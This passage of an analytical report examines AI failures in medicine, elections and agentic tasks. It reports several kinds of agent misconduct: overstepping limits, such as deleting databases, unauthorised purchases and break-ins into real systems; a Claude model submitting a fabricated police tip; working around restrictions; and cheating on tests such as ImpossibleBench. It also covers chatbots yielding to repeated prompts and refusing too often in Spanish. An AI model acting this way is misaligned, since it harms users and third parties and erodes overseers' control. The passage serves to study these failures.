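Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, traced the gap to Epic's definition of sepsis. Epic used billing codes to decide who had it, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it, as Singh explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The Michigan team removed scores that came after a clinician had acted. Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research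 suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Singh did not think Epic had made a mistake in its analysis, but he thought its definition was of little use to a hospital or its patients.

The original model's results varied too much in outside tests for any single figure to describe its performance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Distribution shift between hospitals probably explains part of this range, and differences in how researchers ran the tests may explain some of the rest.

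Epic released a second version in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using data from their own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The new version had an AUC of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original. With the alert threshold set to catch 60% of cases, 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, roughly twice the share for the original. The new version's typical correct warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians first acted as if they suspected sepsis, depending on the health system.

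That is an improvement, but the scores are still easy to misread. They run from 0 to 100, but Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) point out in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. In their nine Massachusetts hospitals, a threshold of only 9 gave the best balance between missed cases and false alarms. It caught 82% of cases, and 11% of the visits it flagged involved sepsis. In the four-system study, the score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss many patients or give its nurses too many alerts. Dutta and colleagues also found that, for the same scores and patients, the AUC was 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis they used.

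The second version of Epic's sepsis model has a form of abstention. Epic advises hospitals to ignore its scores during a patient's first hour if there is no blood count yet, because the scores are unreliable then. At Michigan, 30% of sepsis cases developed in that hour without a blood count, and the researchers excluded them from the accuracy figures. Catching 60% of the remaining cases therefore means catching about 42% of all cases. Abstention is still better than an unreliable score, as long as staff know they have to watch these patients themselves.

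Wong and colleagues report that more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original model in August 2025, compared with 95 using the new one. Their study did not test whether the new model saves lives.

### Chatbots and medical emergencies

Unlike a hospital alert, which goes to trained staff, a health chatbot advises patients directly. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy et al., 2026) tested how well the chatbot judged the urgency of a problem. Clinicians wrote 60 cases, which three doctors independently rated as non-urgent, semi-urgent, urgent or emergencies. The researchers then presented each case in 16 variants, which produced 960 answers.

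AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short* reports that ChatGPT Health treated 52% of emergencies as less urgent than they were and 65% of non-urgent cases as more urgent, but did well on the two groups in between. It recognised strokes and anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. It did worse on diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, and on the early stages of respiratory failure. In one respiratory case, DHInsights reports, it advised the patient to wait even though its own explanation described the danger. A lack of medical knowledge therefore did not cause that error.

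Sending a patient to hospital is the cautious choice for a chatbot, much like abstaining. A cautious chatbot would overrate many mild cases but miss few emergencies, whereas ChatGPT Health did badly on both mild cases and emergencies. The four-level scale explains some of this pattern, because emergencies can only be rated too low and non-urgent cases only too high. Making the chatbot more cautious would send even more people with minor complaints to hospital, so it has to become better at telling mild cases from emergencies.

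The wording of a case also affected the advice. When the wording played down the symptoms, the odds of a shift towards less urgent care rose almost twelvefold, according to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026). If the chance of such a shift was otherwise 5%, it would rise to about 38%. Real patients often play down their symptoms, so a health chatbot has to cope with this in normal use. The study found no significant effect of race or gender.

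The 52% comes from a small set of written cases, each with 16 variants that can't be counted as separate patients, so it doesn't measure how often ChatGPT Health misses real emergencies. ChatGPT Health could do better with real patients if most emergencies have obvious signs. It could also do worse, because a written case supplies the relevant facts and a frightened person may leave some out.

A trial by Bean and colleagues suggests that people often fail to get the right diagnosis from a chatbot even when the model can provide it. About 1,300 members of the public worked through medical scenarios, some of them with the help of GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all released in 2024. The models named the condition far more often when given the scenario directly than people did when using them. People with a chatbot did no better than those who relied on their usual sources. In real use, the patient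 has to mention the important symptom and then recognise the right suggestion among several. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but that will help such users only if the models also ask better questions and give clearer advice.

### Fewer errors in Nairobi's clinics

AI can also reduce medical errors when it checks a clinician's decisions. Penda Health runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a one-year internship. Its tool, AI Consult, uses GPT-4o to review the patient's record in the background at each important step of a visit, but the clinician still makes every decision. The tool shows green when it finds no problem, yellow when it has advice the clinician can ignore, and red when the clinician must read a warning before continuing.

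*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to 106 clinicians, about half of whom had an AI decision support tool. Independent doctors reviewed records of the visits for mistakes.

| Type of error | Reduction with AI Consult | Visits needed to prevent one error |
|---|---|---|
| Taking the patient's history | 32% | 11.3 |
| Choosing tests | 10% | 27.8 |
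| Diagnosis | 16% | 18.1 |
| Treatment | 13% | 13.9 |

These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 55% to 48%. The tool therefore helped where mistakes were common, but most of them remained. A hospital with fewer errors would probably gain less.

Patients whose clinicians had the tool did not clearly recover better. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of them said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people with minor illnesses recover anyway, so a real benefit would be hard to detect this way. The tool may also have improved the records more than the care, since the reviewing doctors saw only what clinicians had written down. Penda and OpenAI employees wrote almost all of the study, which is another reason to want an independent trial. They did publish the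 less favorable result about patients. They also reported that language models acting as reviewers found 22% fewer treatment errors with the tool, while the doctors found 13% fewer.

Much of the success came from choosing when the tool should alert clinicians. An earlier version ran only when clinicians pressed a button, and they used it in only about 60% of visits. In early tests of the new version, red warnings appeared so often for gaps in a patient's history that Penda had to make them harder to trigger. Clinicians also learned from the warnings. Among those who had the tool, the share of visits in which its first response was red fell from 45% to 35%.

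The arrangement limits the harm from a wrong answer. If AI Consult raises a needless warning, the clinician loses a few moments, and if it misses a problem, the patient is usually no worse off than without it. This holds only while clinicians keep using their own judgment and do not treat a green mark as proof that nothing is wrong. Penda's safety reports contained no case in which the tool's advice actively caused harm.

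### Voting rules before the 2026 midterms

Chatbots make errors even about voting procedures, for which officials publish definite answers. Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good tested seven products with questions taken from Google's autocomplete suggestions: ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and Google's two AI search features. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports that 13.9% of answers about voting procedures in an October sample contained an outdated or inaccurate fact. Some of these errors were harmless, but 5.9% of answers could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

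Error rates depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude's answers about voting were wrong or outdated one time in three, Copilot's one in four and ChatGPT's one in ten. Bot Mutiny's summary of NPR's coverage, *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), reports that Claude, for example, gave registration deadlines for a Michigan district that were later than the real ones.

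Anthropic replied that some of the testing had used its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit said it had compared answers from that interface with those on the web and found them similar. Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's answers about elections. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes one safeguard, a banner on Claude.ai that directs voters to TurboVote, a nonpartisan information service. The banner could help a voter who notices it, but it does not correct a wrong answer.

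In another test, from June, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) asked six models 15 ordinary voter questions for each of ten states, in English and Spanish, with web search on. Their paper, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, gives the model versions.

| Model | Accurate and complete in English | Accurate and complete in Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 89% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | under 64% |
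| Grok 4.3 | 66% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64% | 50% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63% | 40% |
| Muse Spark | 61% | 38% |

In English, 12% of all answers were outdated or inaccurate, and de la Fuente and colleagues count only these as answers that could mislead a voter. That figure may be too low, because another 16% were incomplete, which by their definition includes answers that could lead to a rejected ballot or a missed deadline. However, they deliberately chose states with recent changes to election rules or disputes over them, so the results are probably worse than a national average would be. They also asked each question only once and reached five of the six models through developer interfaces.

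Web search did not solve the problem. Anthropic had reported in April that Sonnet 4.6 searched the web for 95% of questions about the midterms. But a search can return an outdated page, or the model can leave out an exception that the right page includes. De la Fuente and colleagues found no clear relationship between the kinds of source a model cited and its accuracy, so voters cannot judge an answer by the sources it lists.

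Chow's rule sets a strict threshold here because checking takes so little time. Suppose a voter needs three minutes to find the official page and would give up five hours to avoid losing their vote. The voter should rely on the chatbot only if the chance of a misleading answer is under 1%, compared with 5.9% across the seven products in October. Instead of refusing, a chatbot can help the voter by answering and linking to the official page. Neither test measured how often voters get the rules wrong without AI, so the results do not show whether chatbots leave voters worse informed overall.

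A rule of abstention also has to hold when a user asks again. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) describes a separate test by NPR as part of a wider account of chatbots that recommend candidates. Bot Mutiny reports that Meta AI, Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini all declined at first to recommend candidates in New York races. After two or three prompts, often including a claim that the user was in a hurry, all except Gemini supplied a list. OpenAI objected that the test was designed to provoke a particular response and did not represent normal use. Anthropic said that Claude's lists answered the criteria in the prompts, and that it had since updated Claude's instructions. OpenAI's objection is fair regarding how often this happens, but it is not unusual for a voter to be in a hurry.

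Chatbots also harm users when they decline to answer too often, and this affected Spanish speakers more. Gardner reports that in the nonprofit's test, 32% of Spanish questions about voting produced a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English. When the chatbots did answer in Spanish and cite an official source, only 15% of those citations led to a page in Spanish.

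## AI agents that cause damage while carrying out a task

An AI agent takes actions itself, so a mistake may take effect before anyone sees it, whereas a voter who gets a wrong deadline from a chatbot can still look it up before acting. In one incident in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs in his neighbourhood. The agent bought a dozen for about $31 with his card instead of listing the options.

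Some actions also cannot be undone. While clearing temporary files for one project, Google's Antigravity agent deleted an entire drive partition with a command that bypasses the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. Users cannot always stop an agent in time, even when they notice the problem early. A director at Meta watched an agent built with OpenClaw delete emails from her inbox and repeatedly told it to stop, but it continued. By the time she reached her computer and ended the program, it had permanently deleted more than 200 emails.

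An agent can also harm people who have no connection with it or its user. One agent, while testing what a booking system would let it do, removed another member from a waiting list and could not restore that person's place.

### Replit, Kiro and PocketOS

Companies often give coding agents access to the systems their customers depend on. Wang and colleagues describe three cases in which such an agent deleted something it should not have.

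| | Replit, July 2025 | Kiro, December 2025 | PocketOS, April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | Write code for a company founder, with a freeze on all changes | Fix a bug at Amazon Web Services | Do a routine job on a test copy of the system |
| Access | The live database | An engineer's elevated permissions | A digital key for managing domains, which also allowed the deletion of live data |
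| Action | Ran destructive commands during the freeze | Deleted the environment in order to recreate it | Deleted the live database |
| Loss | The database | About 13 hours of a service in mainland China | The database and all its volume-level backups |

The founder had repeatedly told Replit's agent not to change anything. But this freeze existed only as an instruction in the conversation, and the agent could still delete the database. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) notes that the agent ran several commands with serious consequences without needing approval for each one. Wang and colleagues argue that a prohibition in the prompt is not a real barrier, because an agent treats it as one request among others.

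Amazon normally requires two people to approve a change to a live system. But Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, was working with an engineer's permissions, which let it bypass this rule. A person with the same permissions could have caused the same outage, so Amazon's access controls were partly to blame. The agent's choice of repair also mattered, since deleting a live environment is a drastic way to fix a bug. According to Wang and colleagues, this was at least the second such disruption within months, and Amazon tightened its review rules only afterwards.

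At PocketOS, the deletion took about nine seconds, so a supervisor watching the screen could hardly have stopped it. The agent had also deleted the backups, which would have been the obvious way to recover.

All three agents presumably wrote code well enough for people to rely on them. But even rare failures matter when one mistake can do great damage. If an agent saves a company $50 on each task but destroys $1 million worth of data once in 10,000 tasks, the data losses average $100 a task. The company would lose an average of $50 a task overall, even though the agent avoids disaster 99.99% of the time.

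### What the incident collections count

Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University drew 695 incidents from two public databases and sorted them into 12 kinds of failure. An incident can belong to more than one kind.

| Stage | Kinds of failure, with the number of incidents |
|---|---|
| While the agent works | Actions beyond the request (261), unclear source of information (224), unclear role of the agent (88), insufficient control (81), limited visibility (38) |
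| Once something has gone wrong | Unnoticed error (152), no time to intervene (60), failed attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person (42), no effective repair (42) |
| Over longer use | Drift in behaviour (56), unhealthy dependency (54), authority that spreads beyond its purpose (44) |

In about 65% of the incidents, a person took part at every step, and in the rest the agent worked largely by itself. All 12 kinds occurred in both groups, but with different consequences. For example, an image tool and Operator both did more than they were asked. The image tool lightened an Asian student's skin when she wanted a photograph to look more professional, and Operator spent money.

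Wang and colleagues conclude that a failure depends more on how much the agent does between human checks, and on whether anyone can reverse the result, than on the model's competence. Their conclusion is persuasive about the size of the damage, but the model's ability still matters. A model capable enough to leave live data alone during a job on a test system would have done no harm at PocketOS, even with the same key.

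Kumar and colleagues' registry contains 487 records of events that became public between 2022 and September 2026. In 92 of them, something went wrong without an attacker, and 87 of those caused real harm. However, the registry also covers autonomous machines in the physical world, and its detailed counts imply that only 38 of the 92 involve a generative AI agent that took the action itself. Of those 38, 34 caused harm.

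Neither collection gives a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks agents carried out in the same period. The 34 harmful cases would amount to about one in 29,000 tasks if agents carried out a million, or one in 29 million if they carried out a billion. The collections also miss an unknown number of failures, since a company that restores its data within an hour has little reason to tell anyone. Wang and colleagues checked 280 of the 2,775 records in their two databases that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the study, which suggests that the search missed about 230 in all.

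Percentages within the registry can also be misleading. Among records in which a generative AI agent acted, 54% of those about fully autonomous systems involved real harm, compared with 8% of those about assistants. Kumar and colleagues warn against drawing any conclusion about autonomy from these figures, because 76 of the 83 records about assistants come from researchers who demonstrated or reported a weakness, usually before it had hurt anybody. Their employer sells security products for agents, so it would have gained from a more alarming interpretation.

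The registry is more useful for finding gaps in safety tests. Kumar and colleagues compared it with InjecAgent and found that all 1,054 InjecAgent test cases involved an attacker's hidden instruction. A buyer who relied on that test would not learn whether an agent might delete a database during ordinary work.

A developer that keeps transcripts of its agents' work can calculate how often incidents occur, but the rate depends heavily on which transcripts it includes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. The company found three of them among about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it thought Claude might have reached the internet, a rate of one in 47,000. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds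 and found only the same four cases, a rate of one in 120 million.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports a much higher rate in a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. The institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and the usual safeguards off. In nine of 43 runs (21%), the model took actions outside the test that affected real people and organisations. A company could not use any of these rates to predict how often a coding agent will damage its database.

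### Tasks with no permitted solution

In some of the UK runs, a faulty prompt had led the model to treat the task as unsolvable. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) covers 22 incidents, nearly all from tests or training. Bouke found that in six of them the agent could not complete its task within the limits. In 13, the agent carried on when it could have stopped or asked a person for help.

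Bouke treats an agent's work as a series of attempts. Each attempt may complete the task, end with the agent stopping, break a limit, or lead to another attempt. If the chances stay the same throughout and the agent can try as often as it likes, the chance that it eventually breaks a limit is

P = b ÷ (b + c + s)

where b is the chance of breaking a limit at each attempt, c the chance of completing the task and s the chance of stopping. The table gives some invented examples.

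| | Completes the task | Stops | Breaks a limit | Breach within 20 attempts | Breach eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible task | 20% | 1% | 1% | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Impossible task | 0% | 1% | 1% | 17% | 50% |
| Impossible task, agent readier to stop | 0% | 9% | 1% | 9% | 10% |

The agent's chance of breaking a limit on each attempt is the same in all three rows. The impossible task is riskier because the agent never finishes and so makes many more attempts. An agent that stops more readily is much less risky, even if its chance of misbehaving on each attempt stays the same.

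In 2026, during a test of hacking skills, OpenAI's agents improvised a shared message board and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI named impossible tasks as one of the causes, along with the models' persistence over long tasks. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198. Bouke calculates that agents were about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task there as one that some model had solved. Impossibility may not explain the whole gap, because unsolved tasks are not necessarily impossible and may differ from solved ones in other ways.

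Giving the agent an acceptable way to stop seems to help. ImpossibleBench consists of coding tasks whose automatic tests contradict the written instructions, so an agent can pass only by cheating. GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the tasks in one set, but on only 9% when it could flag a task for human review. But the option has to work. In one of Anthropic's four incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abandon its task, and a misconfiguration kept the command from working. The model tried to give up seven more times, Bouke reports.

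An agent may also stay within its limits but fail to report an obstacle. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) point out in *Designing for Doubt* that an agent that goes ahead despite a gap in its information typically doesn't record the gap or the assumption it used to fill it. Suppose a manager asks an agent to add up a year's sales from 12 monthly files, and one file is missing. If the agent adds up the other 11 without mentioning the gap, the total will be about 8% too low but look complete, which is worse for the manager than an error message.

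### The false police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes less serious incidents on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Claude models used a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form, reached data that required payment or special access, and got around limits on a tool for reading web pages. Anthropic calls most of this behaviour persistence, in which Claude cannot complete a task as given and "works around a restriction instead of stopping".

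Anthropic says the cases had minimal effect on the real world. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the report doesn't give the number of incidents or the share of runs affected, and that nobody outside the company has checked its account. Anthropic has switched off live internet access in all its internal tests until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

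In the best-known case, on 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it submitted a tip through the form on a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model as writing, "I recall seeing someone matching the description", although the page contained no description of a suspect.

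The website marked Claude's false tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them on 7 October, more than 11 weeks later, and they called the delay "unacceptable". If the website had forwarded the tip, detectives might have spent time looking for a witness who did not exist.

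Nothing had blocked the task, so persistence does not explain this case well. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out forms in general. Most people would not need a separate rule against lying to the police, and an agent that does is hard to instruct safely, because nobody can list every harmful thing it might do on a random web page.

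### Scores that reward guessing

Agents may carry on partly because developers reward them for finishing. Suppose a test gives one point for a completed task and nothing otherwise. An agent that lacks a customer's account number and guesses, with a 30% chance of being right, scores 0.3 points on average, while an agent that stops to ask may score nothing. If the test also deducted ten points for changing the wrong account, guessing would score −6.7 on average and stopping would be better.

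Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian call this incentive compliance bias and trace it through training, benchmarks and the measures companies use to judge their products. They cite an earlier finding that graders of web agents gave a score of zero both to an agent that declined to act and to one that leaked a user's credit card details. They argue for informed abstention, which means that an agent pauses before a specific action, says what is missing and asks for it. The agent does not give up the task. It should pause in three situations:

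- **It lacks necessary information.** A manager asks it to give Sarah a bonus, but does not say which Sarah or how much.
- **It cannot confirm the state of the system.** A web page gives no sign of whether an earlier step succeeded.
- **Nobody has approved the action.** The next step would make a binding commitment or a major change that the user has not explicitly authorised.

Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian tested seven models in simulated personnel and computer administration work. The agent should have paused in 120 scenarios and had everything it needed to go ahead in another 24. They compared agents with no added policy, agents with a written instruction to pause when necessary, and agents whose actions first had to pass a check by a separate program. Each cell gives the share of hazardous actions blocked, followed by the share of authorised tasks completed.

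| Model | No added policy | Written instruction | Separate check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% / 79% | 83% / 4% | 90% / 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 51% / 92% | 63% / 83% | 88% / 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 62% / 29% | 76% / 8% | 90% / 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80% / 46% | 82% / 63% | 91% / 92% |

With the written instruction, GPT-4o completed only one of the 24 authorised tasks, because it kept asking for confirmation that the user had already given. The same instruction made Gemini 2.5 Pro more useful, so a company cannot assume that wording that works with one model will work with another. The separate check did better, but the test favoured it because the scenarios contained the gaps that the check is meant to detect, and real work will include other gaps. For example, the agent that sent the false police tip had made up the information the form required, so the form had no missing information.

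### Misunderstanding or willingness

An agent may cross a limit through incompetence, because it misreads the limit, loses track of it or mistakes a real system for a simulation. It may also recognise the limit and cross it anyway to finish the task. Anthropic uses the term "agentic misalignment" for another case, in which a model pursues its own motivation against a user's instructions. Anthropic's four incidents can be explained without agentic misalignment, because the models kept trying to solve the exercises they had been given.

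Good evidence shows that misunderstanding causes some breaches. In one experiment that Bouke reviews, the experimenters weakened the limits in agents' instructions and gave the agents an opportunity to cross those limits. In high-risk settings, the agents did so in 62% of runs, but in none after the experimenters restored the original limits. The rate was 87% when the system dropped the limits while shortening an earlier part of the conversation to save space. An agent that obeys a limit only when it can see it lacks information. Google's Gemini also broke into real systems three times during a test, but stopped each time once it recognised that the target was real.

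Other evidence suggests that agents are sometimes willing to take actions they know may be harmful or out of scope. Anthropic had told the models in its four incidents that they were in a simulation without internet access, which could explain their behaviour. So it edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, even though it acknowledged a greater possibility of real harm. An independent investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion concluded that the agents knew they were acting out of scope. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody asks Claude to carry out a cyberattack. That is plausible for break-ins, but the agents at Replit, Amazon and PocketOS caused damage while doing ordinary work.

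The agents' own explanations are poor evidence of why they deleted data. Replit's agent wrote afterwards that it had deleted the database "without permission", and the agent at PocketOS wrote, "I violated every principle I was given". A model can produce a fitting apology by reading back through the conversation, whatever caused the deletion, so these statements do not establish that the agents knew the rules when they broke them.

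A better test would recreate the situation with harmless copies of the systems and run it many times. In some runs, the experimenter could remind the agent of the freeze just before it acts. If the deletions stopped, the agent had probably lost track of the freeze, and if they continued, it was probably willing to override it. Other runs could give the agent an easy way to report that the task is impossible. A large drop in breaches, like the one GPT-5 showed in ImpossibleBench, would suggest that the agent breaks limits mainly when it has no acceptable alternative.

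Tests of AI agents should record attempts at prohibited actions as well as damage. In one study that Bouke cites, an agent attempted a prohibited action in 82% of runs but succeeded in only 41%, because the environment blocked the rest. Counting only the damage would make the agent seem half as likely to misbehave as it was. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that models in its recent internal tests had used several misconfigurations, although none led to a break-in elsewhere. Harmless cases like these can reveal an agent's tendencies before it gets access to anything valuable.

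More capable models should cross limits less often if agents do so because they misunderstand them, but may succeed at it more often if agents are willing to cross them. In OpenAI's hacking test, almost no agents used the improvised message board at the three lowest settings for how long a model reasons, but about 7% did at the highest. Another study found no unauthorised actions in 840 runs at either low or maximum effort, but its tasks were possible and its software blocked the prohibited tools. More reasoning therefore seems most dangerous when an agent has an impossible task and an available way around the rules.

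## Why human supervisors miss errors

Organisations usually deal with an unreliable AI system by putting a person in charge of it. This works only if the person is watching, can recognise a wrong output, and has the time and authority to reject it. Often at least one of these conditions fails, and the organisation may not find out until an error has taken effect.

### What automation leaves people to do

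The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained the problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), using examples from industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operators the tasks that nobody knew how to automate.

One task of human supervisors is to watch for rare faults. Experiments have shown that even highly motivated people cannot watch something effectively for more than about half an hour if very little happens. Requiring operators to keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

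Operators also have to take over when something goes wrong. Their skills fade without practice, yet emergencies demand more skill than normal operation. Before automation, operators might come in 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for what the plant was doing. A supervisor who suddenly has to take control has no time to prepare this way.

If a company installs a computer because it decides better or faster than people, a person cannot check each decision as it happens. The supervisor can only judge whether the results look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task".

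One reason supervisors miss errors is automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated output without enough scrutiny. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, gave some people a computer aid during simulated flight tasks. Those with the aid missed events that it failed to point out and followed its wrong advice when reliable instruments in front of them contradicted it.

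### How a better system can let more errors through

As in the earlier cost model, the number of errors that take effect depends on how often the system fails and how many of its errors the checker catches. A company might replace a mediocre system with a much better one, and its staff might then become less watchful.

| In 1,000 cases | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 100 | 20 |
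| Share of errors caught | 90% | 40% |
| Errors caught | 90 | 8 |
| Errors that take effect | 10 | 12 |

The new system makes a fifth as many errors as the old one, but undetected errors rise from 1% of cases to 1.2% because staff catch only 40% of its errors, down from 90%. The new system would be safer than the old one only if staff caught more than half of its errors. The company might still prefer it, because its staff correct eight cases in every 1,000 instead of 90.

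People become less vigilant when they supervise machines, and they are worse at noticing failures when a system rarely fails. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an investigation of a fatal crash, reviews studies of people who monitor machines in industry, aviation and air traffic control.

### Uber's test car in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo that Uber was testing killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. She was streaming a television show on her phone and had been looking down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving.

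The software detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It kept switching between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, and each time it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not predict her path. It detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact and then, by design, delayed braking for a second. Uber wanted to avoid hard braking for false alarms and to give the operator time to take over, but the car did not alert the operator when the delay began. Its alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact.

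The operator looked up about a second before the car hit the woman and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to see her and respond. But Uber expected operators to step in only when a collision was imminent, and waiting to see whether the car would brake by itself would have used up part of that time. An operator who waited until the software recognised the emergency and then took a second to react would have had only 0.2 seconds left.

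Uber relied more heavily on the operator because it had removed other safeguards. It had switched off Volvo's emergency braking, partly because Volvo's radar and Uber's could interfere with each other. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking avoided the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three. Uber had also reduced the crew from two people to one in autumn 2017.

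Cameras in the cars filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the video. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones. The investigators found no sign that anyone had checked this operator's video before the crash, and Uber had given her a performance award.

The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate oversight as a contributing one. In *Death By Uber 4*, Marc Green objects that the board blamed her for a loss of vigilance that its own report shows is inevitable. She streamed a show for the whole trip, which is more than a lapse of attention, so she deserves some of the blame. But she had completed the same route 73 times, and Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe alone. When a company asks that many people to watch cars that nearly always drive correctly, it should expect some of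 them to stop watching.

### The Patriot batteries in Iraq

The Patriot, an American air defence system, has an automatic mode in which it fires at a target unless a person stops it. Late on 22 March 2003, in the first days of the Iraq war, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to its base in Kuwait, killing both crew members. The system had classified the descending aircraft as a missile that homes in on radar. The Tornado's transponder, which should have identified it as friendly, had probably failed without the crew's knowledge.

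The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004). If they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its flight path changed. They were formally free to hold fire, but the Army had trained them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system. They also had little information to check the screen against, because their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States and they could reach headquarters only through another battery. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the American investigation found the crew had followed procedures and had not been negligent.

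Commanders then tried to add a human check by leaving the system in automatic mode but keeping the launchers on standby, so that someone could take a second look before anything fired. *Patriot Wars* (2017), by John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years, describes how this went wrong. Radar interference produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to "ready". He meant only to prepare them, but in automatic mode a ready launcher fires, and he did not realise that he was giving permission. The interceptor found no missile and hit a US Navy F-18, killing the pilot. The officer had the authority to refuse the shot, and an Army board wanted to reprimand him for not aborting it, which Hawley thinks was unfair.

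False alarms mattered because nearly everything in the sky was friendly. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of enemy missiles amid some 41,000 coalition flights. If the system misidentified one flight in 20,000 as a missile, it would report about two false missiles alongside the nine real ones. A crew that always trusted it would be right more than 80% of the time and still shoot down about two friendly aircraft.

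Giving people more control is also risky, because ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for a person to manage every step of the defence. Patriot engaged nine of them, and none did any damage. After the F-18 was lost, the Air Force required its own permission for every shot. Hawley points out that getting permission would often have taken too long, and that it was lucky no more missiles came.

### Consultants who accepted a wrong answer

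A supervisor with plenty of time and full authority may still fail to recognise a bad output. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with 758 Boston Consulting Group staff. Some worked without AI, some had GPT-4, and some had GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing prompts. On 18 tasks that suited the model, those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced better work.

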